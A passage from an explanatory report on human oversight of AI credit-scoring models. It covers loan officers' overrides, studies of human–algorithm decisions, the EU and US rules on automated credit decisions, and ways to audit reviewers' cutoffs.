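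| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Change in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Family support | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Long comments | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Comments on business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower from the same hometown | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
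| Application taken in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already used | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approved around a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Approved in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

Favouritism towards borrowers from an officer's hometown seems to have outweighed any advantage the shared background gave in judging their character. Officers also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, whose progress the company displayed on a large screen. Officers may have been less able to supervise the employees who took applications in remote areas.

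Chen and colleagues interpret the next two rows as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it is more accurate. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model". But having loans from several lenders describes the borrower, not the officer's attitude, so it is a weak measure of aversion. Asking for documents the AI has already processed is somewhat better evidence, though a careful officer might do the same to check for errors. The effect of these requests also became too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers accounted for all the features together.

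The last two rows are meant to measure fatigue, and the effects are modest. These effects could also arise if different kinds of borrowers apply at busy times, although random assignment makes it unlikely that those borrowers went to different kinds of officers.

In July 2024, the company began weighting loan quality and the number of approvals equally when evaluating officers. Family support and business prospects became more valuable, and hometown ties and remote areas no longer had a clear effect. But officers did even worse with borrowers who had other loans, and fatigue became noticeable for the first time. Pay that rewards good loans may encourage officers to trust their own judgment more, including when they shouldn't. However, the comparison has no control group, and the company separated loan approval from sales at about the same time.

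### What the profit estimates assume

Nobody knows what would have happened if this lender had followed the AI, so Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu calls this the most troubling assumption.

Suppose the AI recommends a loan of 80,000 yuan, the officer approves 160,000, and the borrower can't keep up with the larger payments. The officer's decision caused the default, but the calculation assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it attributes only part of the loss to the officer. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of late payment changes with the size, price and length of the loan.

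The assumption matters even more for the 61% of loans that the AI would have refused. For these, Chen and colleagues assumed that the lender would have lent the money to other customers at the previous month's average interest rate, and that those customers would have repaid exactly as the original borrower did. If the original borrowers were unusually risky, as the AI predicted, the money would have been safer with other customers, and the officers' overrides look better than they were. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they restricted the data to loans with a low likelihood of default, but this excludes the riskiest applicants, so it can't show whether officers were right to approve them.

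Liu's other main objection is that the data include only approved loans. Under Chinese privacy rules, the company may not keep information about people it refuses. Chen and colleagues reply that the missing applicants are nearly all people whom both the AI and the officer rejected, so officers neither added nor lost value on them. Liu accepts this for the average result but doubts that it holds for the comparisons in the table.

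For example, an officer who hears that a borrower's son will help with repayments may approve the loan, while one who hears that the family has fallen out may refuse it. The data include only the approved loan, so Liu expects them to overstate the benefits of soft information. They may also understate the harm from favouritism and sales pressure, because the missing refusals probably came from stricter officers. The results on algorithm aversion could be wrong in either direction, since an officer who distrusts the AI may approve people it rejects or reject people it approves, and only the approvals are visible.

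Liu asks the researchers to report the percentage of applicants whom the AI approved but officers refused. Below 5%, the problem is minor, but at 20% to 30% the comparisons would need much stronger caveats. The lender could also compare applicants whose AI risk scores are just above or below the cutoff. These applicants should be nearly identical apart from the AI's recommendation, so differences in how officers treated them would be easier to interpret.

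### Why the results differ

The car-loan experiment is consistent with the more favourable ones, because a model can be better than people on average while people still correct some of its mistakes. In earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite, Liu found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender in China. The officers used fewer facts than the model and gave too much weight to striking ones. These weaknesses are reasons not to let officers assess risk from scratch, but officers who start from a good forecast only need to notice what it leaves out.

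To improve on the model, people also need information it lacks. Costello and colleagues' suppliers had that advantage with obscure private companies, but not with companies that had more data available. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a similar pattern outside lending, in a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US car-parts retailer. Letting people adjust the forecasts behind stock decisions raised profit by 4.9% on average, and the benefit was greater for products with less sales history. Car-loan underwriters, by contrast, assess borrowers who apply through a dealership. Indarte asks whether the algorithm would have done as well with small-business loans, where soft information matters more.

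More information can also make loan officers' decisions worse. *Joint Lending, Not Borrowing*, a research project on credit in developing countries, found that credit officers were 28% less likely to assess applications correctly when they received soft information such as the applicant's caste. Officers who showed more bias on a psychological test made worse decisions, particularly about applicants from a different caste. Officers made better decisions in pairs, especially pairs of mixed caste. A lender that wants officers to use interviews may therefore need to limit which facts they can act on.

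Useful information may not improve decisions if people combine it badly with the forecast. The special issue also describes three experiments on predicting demand, in which Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have extra information.

Suppose a loan officer always takes the midpoint between the model's PD and their own estimate. If the model's PD is 10% and the officer has a vague feeling that it should be 18%, the midpoint is 14%, and the officer refuses someone the lender should approve. If the model's PD is 20% but the officer has learned something decisive that puts the true figure at 8%, the midpoint is again 14%, and the officer wrongly refuses the applicant by giving the model too much weight.

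Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which facts the algorithm uses helps them avoid this mistake. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with it. Lenders could use the same approach to discourage double counting.

Incentives also affect how well people override forecasts. The car underwriters gained from each contract, and the Chinese officers did worse when they were behind on approvals. Both groups had a reason unrelated to the applicant's risk to override a good forecast. Wang and colleagues' results show what evaluators can contribute when they choose well when to disagree with the forecast, but a lender with strong sales targets shouldn't expect the same.

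### Good overriders and lucky ones

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant private information and overreact less to striking events.

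If loan officers differ as much, a lender would do best to let a few of them override freely and make the rest follow the model. Chen and colleagues could not test this by comparing officers' backgrounds, because the 24 officers they studied had similar education and experience.

Identifying the officers who override well would take a lot of data. Suppose an officer approves 50 applicants with a PD of 18% against the model's advice. If the officer has no skill at picking them, about nine should default. The interviewer in the earlier example would expect four. But an unskilled officer has about a 4% chance of seeing four or fewer defaults, so about four in 100 such officers would look as good as the interviewer. The lender would have to track officers over more loans before trusting their judgment, and would meanwhile lose money on the loans the unskilled ones approved.

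### Protection against a model that stops working

Lenders vary widely in how much they automate. Khoei calls this variation a puzzle, given the evidence that automated systems raise profits. It may be because some lenders keep people to guard against changes not yet reflected in a model's training data.

Suppose a model trained in good years gives a group of applicants a PD of 10%, but a recession has raised their actual PD to 20%. The lender in the running example would expect a profit on these loans but lose money. The defaults might take months to appear in its records, whereas an officer who hears that a large local employer is closing could start refusing that employer's workers at once.

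This protection is worth having only if officers recognise real changes sooner than the data would and don't react to every alarming headline. The studies that combine people with a model cover too little time to show whether officers can do this. Costello and colleagues measured outcomes for two months, and Chen and colleagues studied loans approved in a single year. Officers can also cause a model to fail. At the US bank that switched to volume pay, the affected officers stopped acting on unfavourable soft information, and the default model then lost its predictive power on their loans.

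The car lender's arrangement is a cheaper way to guard against the model's mistakes. If a lender sends a small random share of applications to people who don't see the model's forecast, it can compare their loans with the model's as repayments come in. A sudden improvement in their loans relative to the model's would suggest that the model had missed something.

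## What the gap means for human oversight of credit scoring

Lenders cannot always remove people from the process, because the law sometimes gives applicants a right to human review. The European Union has the most detailed rules on human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person review, correct or stop an automated decision. In the United States, bank supervisors offer only general guidance on models. Neither the EU rules nor the US guidance sets a cutoff for the reviewer.

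### Automated decisions under EU privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

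A lender can therefore have a person make each decision, which avoids Article 22, or automate decisions under one of the exceptions and offer human review to applicants who want it. A court ruling in December 2023 made the first option harder to use. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit bureau Schufa supplied negative information about her. Schufa told OQ her score but withheld the factors and their weights. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

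The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was concerned that otherwise neither the credit bureau nor the bank would have to explain the refusal properly, because the bureau would not count as the decision maker and the bank generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates the score.

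The ruling depends on this factual finding about how banks use the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). By the same reasoning, a lender whose staff accept every recommendation from its own model may still be making automated decisions under the law, though this is less certain because the case concerned an outside credit bureau.

### A right to review for consumer loans

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers a broader right. Under Article 18, consumers can request human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The right therefore covers cases like the yellow ones at German banks, which an analyst decides after seeing the model's result. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented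 Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*.

A consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much in practice.

Article 18 also comes closest to setting a legal cutoff, because it allows a lender to provide credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is "likely" to meet the obligations. If "likely" means more likely than not, the limit is a PD of 50%, at which the lender in the running example would lose an average of $2,100 per loan. A court might read the word more strictly. Either way, the rule doesn't oblige a lender to approve anyone, so a reviewer who refuses every applicant with a PD above 8% complies with it.

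The same article requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the interest of the consumer, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. A reviewer could take this to mean that lenders should use the borrower's best cutoff instead of their own. In the earlier examples, the borrower's best cutoff was 25% for a loan that greatly helps the borrower and 9.1% for a small, expensive one. The directive gives no method for choosing this cutoff.

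### The AI Act and US guidance

The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. These requirements don't yet apply to credit scoring. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

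US supervisors replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical credit models but not generative AI or AI agents, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it.

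Its sections on model use, validation and governance don't cover loan officers' overrides or approval cutoffs. They do recommend comparing forecasts with outcomes, which helps evaluate expert judgment when a model's design relies on it. A bank could evaluate its officers' overrides the same way. More detailed US rules seem unlikely soon, because Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, thinks banks should decide how best to use new technology (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

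| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of a reviewer | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Intervene on request after a fully automated decision | None |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Start date 20 November 2026 | Explain, listen and review on request | Repayment must be "likely" |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Understand the system and be able to reverse its output | None |
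| US model guidance | In effect but not enforceable | Nothing specific | None |

The best cutoff depends on what each loan earns and what a default costs, so lawmakers have a good reason not to set a single number. They could still have required lenders to give reviewers a cutoff, but none of these rules does.

### When review only changes the cutoff

Suppose the lender in the running example uses a model that refuses applicants with a PD above 13.8%, its most profitable cutoff. A reviewer then checks every application the model would approve. The reviewer knows nothing that the model doesn't, but refuses anyone above 8%. An applicant with a PD of 11% would have earned the lender

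0.89 × $800 − 0.11 × $5,000 = $162

on average, and the reviewer turns that applicant away.

If 1,000 people apply and their PDs are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, the reviewer refuses 145 people whom the model would have approved. About 129 of them would have repaid and 16 would have defaulted. The lender's expected profit falls by about $24,300, or 18%, even though the default rate on approved loans improves from 6.9% to 4%.

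The lender has moved to a stricter lending policy that its credit committee never chose, and the reviewer has not corrected any error in the model.

The effect is different if reviewers see only refused applicants who ask for a review, as under the Consumer Credit Directive. These applicants all have a PD above the lender's cutoff of 13.8%, so a reviewer with an 8% cutoff will confirm every refusal unless there is new information. Even then, the review is unlikely to help the applicant, because the information would have to be very strong. To reverse the refusal of an applicant with a PD of 18%, a favourable fact would have to be 2.5 times as common among people who repay as among people who default, compared with 1.4 times if the reviewer used the lender's cutoff.

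A lenient reviewer causes the opposite problem. A reviewer with a 20% cutoff would approve everyone who asked for a review and had a PD between 13.8% and 20%. If those PDs were evenly spread, the lender would lose an average of about $180 per loan.

### What a reviewer needs to know

To improve on the model, a reviewer must know something that moves an applicant's PD across the cutoff. Suppose 100 applicants all have a forecast PD of 11%. Ten have just lost their jobs, which is not yet in the model's data, and their true PD is 47%. The other 90 have a true PD of 7%.

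| Reviewer | Loans approved | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the model | 100 | $16,200 |
| Has an 8% cutoff and no new information | 0 | $0 |
| Has an 8% cutoff and finds the job losses | 90 | $35,460 |
| Has a 13.8% cutoff and finds the job losses | 90 | $35,460 |

The reviewer's cutoff makes no difference once the job losses are known, because no applicant's true PD is between 8% and 13.8%. It matters most when the reviewer has little information.

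Refusing an applicant who has lost a job saves the lender $1,926 on average, while refusing an applicant who hasn't costs it $394. A reviewer can therefore wrongly refuse almost five applicants for each job loss found before the review loses money. A reviewer who refused applicants at random would wrongly refuse nine for each job loss found.

The right to express a point of view can help here, because applicants often know relevant facts that are missing from the model's data. The German parents on parental leave, for example, could explain that their drop in income was temporary. But people who ask for a review have an incentive to mention only favourable facts. If applicants who will default claim to have a new job as often as those who will repay, the claim doesn't help the reviewer distinguish between them. It becomes useful when the reviewer checks it, for instance by asking for the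 contract.

### Reviewers who always agree

A reviewer who agrees with every recommendation corrects none of the model's errors. At $30 per application, reviewing the 100 applicants in the table this way would cost the lender $3,000. Such a review may also fail to satisfy the law if courts extend the reasoning in the Schufa case to lenders' own models.

But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. The best reviewer in the table agrees with the model 90% of the time, and would agree more often with a better model. The important measure is how reviewers respond when the model is wrong.

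*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people. Participants made predictions and could take a recommendation from either an algorithm or another, equally accurate participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendations raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments made decisions less accurate overall, and participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

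Letting people intervene can therefore make an automated system more acceptable but less accurate. The participants were not loan officers and had no approval cutoff to apply, so the experiment is evidence about how people spot errors, not about how strict they are. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to fear that bored staff will miss mistakes by models that are usually right, but this fear doesn't show how often that happens.

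### Professionals who oversee a biased system

The AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect people from discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether oversight does this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. In the banking version, members of the public had received money that tripled, and had decided how much to give back. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to lend to. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers returned.

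About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "generic" AI system that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally. Across the two professions, the generic system shifted their choices against women and Italians. People working alone had shown a bias against men, which disappeared with the fair system, but the bias over nationality remained. The warning evidently didn't lead people to correct the generic system's biases.

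The professionals didn't follow either system closely, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, though that benefit is probably overstated because the AI was trained on the same pool of applicants it was rating. Even so, the professionals adopted some of the AI's bias while making little use of its ability to predict repayment.

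The experiment can't show how strict the professionals were, because they had to lend to one person in every pair. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an employer's written policy may influence reviewers more than a general instruction to watch for bias.

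### Regulators' doubts in 2026

Some regulators have begun to question whether checking individual AI outputs is a good safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, suggest that keeping overall accountability matters more. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a person to check everything an AI agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Participants in industry discussions also saw AI agents as a challenge to this kind of human control, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

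In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 sound practices for using AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes one of them, which is to match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at large scale influenced the proposals.

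These doubts mostly concern generative AI and agents that may take far more actions than people can check. They apply more to small consumer loans that a lender approves by the thousand than to a business loan that a banker can study for an hour. The studies by Sele and Chugunova and by Gaudeul and colleagues point to a different problem, because participants had time to look at each case and still intervened poorly.

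Lenders could instead move people to a different part of the process. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that forecasts that people will do fewer tasks themselves and spend more time setting boundaries and overseeing outcomes. For a credit model, the most important boundary is the cutoff. In the running example, a committee that corrected the cutoff from 8% to 13.8% would earn the lender an extra $24,300 per 1,000 applicants without anyone rereading individual files.

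### What people still contribute

A good cutoff doesn't help an applicant whose file is wrong. If a credit report contains another person's debts, the model will give a precise forecast based partly on debts the applicant doesn't owe, and the applicant may be the only person who knows. Such errors can be serious for the people affected even when they are too rare for a lender to notice in its overall results. The studies of overrides also found that officers can improve decisions when they have information the model lacks.

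Human reviewers can also give reasons and respond to objections, which matters to applicants even if the decision stays the same. But they can explain only what the lender knows. With a score like Schufa's, a reviewer might be able to explain the bank's cutoff but not why the applicant was above it.

Another argument for keeping people involved is that an applicant or a court can hold a person or a company responsible, but not a model. This works only if the person has enough information and authority to change the result. Otherwise the lender is blaming employees for decisions they don't control, which is the "accountability laundering" that Xu and Dean warn about. Blame for defaults can also make reviewers too strict. A lender can reduce this pressure by making the committee answerable for the cutoff and the reviewer answerable for checking the facts.

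### Giving reviewers a cutoff

The simplest remedy is to write the cutoff down. The lender in the running example could tell reviewers to approve an applicant if, given everything they know, they expect fewer than about one in seven such borrowers to default. Reviewers would record their own estimate of the probability of default with each decision. To refuse someone with a forecast of 11%, a reviewer would have to enter an estimate above 13.8% and state the fact that justified it.

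The evidence for this is indirect. Most of Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists came close to the cutoff their pay implied. Green and Chen's participants had no target, and their cutoff shifted when they saw a forecast. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of having a target. Botzer and colleagues' participants knew the payoffs and still set poor thresholds. No published study appears to have compared loan reviewers with and without a written cutoff.

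A reviewer could also get around the rule by raising the estimate to fit a decision they had already made. The record would still be useful, because the lender could later compare the estimates with repayments. Writing down the cutoff takes little work, and the Consumer Credit Directive already requires lenders to document how they assess applicants. A written cutoff would also give the lender a concrete answer for applicants who ask for an explanation. None of this will work for long if the reviewer earns more by applying a different cutoff.

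Lenders can also log the reasons for overrides. The Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied required this, and its officers added more value on loans with long comments. That may be because officers write more when they know more, not because writing improves their decisions. Logs are most useful when a lender groups the overrides by reason. If loans that reviewers approved because of a new contract default 8% of the time, against a forecast of 18%, the lender has grounds to trust that reason and could add it to the model.

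If McLaughlin and Spiess's model is right, reviewers who had to give reasons only when they disagreed with a recommendation would follow recommendations they had good reason to reject. A lender could reduce this effect by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

### Auditing decisions near the cutoff

Audits of marginal cases have the strongest research behind them. Dobbie and colleagues compared strict and lenient examiners at a British lender and showed that an audit can find a misplaced standard, but they did not show that reviewers change their behaviour when they learn the results. Such a comparison requires the lender to assign applications to reviewers at random.

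Comparing reviewers doesn't help if they are all too strict, so the lender may also have to approve some applicants they refused. In the running example, the reviewer refused 145 applicants whom the model would have approved, and the lender could approve 50 of them, chosen at random, as a trial. If the model is right, about five will default and the trial will earn around $8,400. If the reviewer is right and the true PD is 25%, about 12 or 13 will default and the trial will lose $32,500.

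The lender could side with the model if eight or fewer borrowers defaulted and with the reviewer if nine or more did. It would then be wrong about one time in eleven in either case. The result might take a year or more. Borrowers who default would be worse off for having taken part, so the lender should leave out anyone for whom the reviewer found a specific, serious problem. The trial would then test only refusals based on general caution.

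A lender could find out faster whether a reviewer is attentive by adding files with a known mistake, such as an income with an extra zero or debts that belong to someone else, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Out of 20 such files, a reviewer who notices 80% of errors would catch about 16, and one who notices 20% would catch about four. With a pass mark of 11, the lender would misjudge either reviewer less than once in 300 tests. The lender should also count how many sound files the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who expects planted errors may start rejecting every file.

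No published study appears to have tested whether loan reviewers catch deliberately planted errors. Such a test is worth trying because Sele and Chugunova's participants intervened least when the algorithm was most wrong, and ordinary agreement rates would not reveal that weakness. The test should use invented files so that no real applicant depends on whether the reviewer notices the error.

The same method can test a reviewer's cutoff without waiting to see who repays. The lender can plant complete, accurate files that contain nothing unusual and have PDs of 9%, 11% and 13%. A reviewer who refuses these applicants and can't point to a new fact is using a stricter cutoff than the lender's.
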